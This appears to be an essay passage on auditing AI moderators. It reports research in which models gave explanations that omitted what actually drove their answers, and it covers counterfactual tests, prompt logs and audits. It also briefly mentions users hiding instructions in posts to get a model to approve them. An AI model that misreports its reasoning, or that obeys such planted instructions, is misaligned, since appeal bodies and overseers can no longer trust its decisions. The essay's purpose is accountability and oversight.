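A language model can write an explanation for every verdict, but the explanation may not describe what caused the verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after showing them examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

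Anthropic reported a similar problem in 2025 with models that reason step by step before answering. When a hint that researchers had put in a question changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but an operator should not assume the problem has gone away.

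An operator can test an explanation by changing the story and running the model again. Suppose a model says it rejected a story because the heroine's affair ends happily. The operator gives her an unhappy ending, then separately restores the original ending and changes the author's name. Because models can be inconsistent, the operator runs each version 20 times:

| Version | Times rejected |
|---|---|
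| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Unhappy ending | 17 of 20 |
| Original ending, different author's name | 6 of 20 |

In this example, the model's explanation is misleading because it cites the ending, which barely affects the verdict, and omits the author's name, which affects it a lot. The model may also be treating some authors unfairly.

The test can also mislead. The model might have had two sufficient reasons for rejecting the story, in which case removing one would not change the verdict. A new ending could alter the tone of earlier scenes. Operators would need to try several changes, so the test is more practical for an audit than for every appeal.

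An explanation of a decision can be useful even if it doesn't give the real cause. A person hearing an appeal can ask whether the stated reason justifies the decision, and overturn the decision if it doesn't. Jackman did not need to know what the Review Board's members privately thought about *Gender Queer*. But a fluent explanation can discourage people from appealing or make an arbitrary decision look careful, as ChatGPT's reasons did on the spreadsheet of humanities grants.

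### Prompts, logs and test cases

Researchers and regulators can check an AI moderator more easily if they know its instructions. Publishing the policy prompt would let users see whether it defines terms such as "immoral", but it would not show how the model interprets those definitions or prove that the platform is using the published version.

Publishing a chatbot's instructions has already been useful. In May 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the instructions for its chatbot Grok, after an unauthorised change led Grok to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but they could not tell from this alone how much the new instruction had contributed.

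A version log would record the date of every change to the prompt and the model. Someone appealing could then find out which rule and model the platform had used to judge their post. Without the log, an appeal body might be unable to reproduce the original decision and could review a newer model's verdict instead.

The platform could also keep a fixed set of public test cases and rerun them after each update. It should publish the changed verdicts as well as the totals. Suppose the old and new versions each reject 100 of 500 stories, but the new one accepts 30 that the old one rejected and rejects 30 that the old one accepted. The totals are the same even though 60 verdicts have changed. Running each version several times would show how many of these changes were due to chance.

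A company might tune its model to do well on public test cases without improving it elsewhere. To guard against this, an outside auditor could keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. The auditor would also need to draw the random sample used to estimate the error rate, since a company that chose the sample could leave out embarrassing decisions.

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit each year, but the platforms choose and pay their auditors, who may hope for more work from the same client. Hollywood studios similarly paid for the office that judged their films. The Act also gives approved researchers access to some platform data, which makes it easier to check an auditor's conclusions.

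### Costs and evasion

Individual appeals can be expensive because the work grows with the number of complaints. At five minutes each, 20,000 appeals would take about 1,670 hours. A random audit in which three people review each of 1,000 posts would take 250 hours at the same speed. The precision of an audit depends mainly on sample size, so a platform that removed 100 million posts would not need a much larger sample.

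Films would take longer to audit, since three people each watching 1,000 two-hour films would need 6,000 hours in total. A streaming service could sample fewer films and accept a wider margin of error, or audit only its refusals and most severe cuts. Smaller platforms could share test cases and auditors.

The other common objection is that published rules help people evade them. This is a serious problem when a rule depends on easily disguised details, such as banned words, but less serious for a value test. If a screenwriter reads a rule against portraying adultery with approval and rewrites the film to remove the approval, the writer has obeyed the rule.

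Some people would exploit weaknesses in the model. A user might hide an instruction in a post that tells the model to approve it, or add a disclaimer that would fool the model but not a human reader. Platforms have a good reason to keep their defences against such tricks, and some of their test cases, confidential. They can still publish the rule, because users need to know what it forbids but don't need to know how the platform detects cheating.
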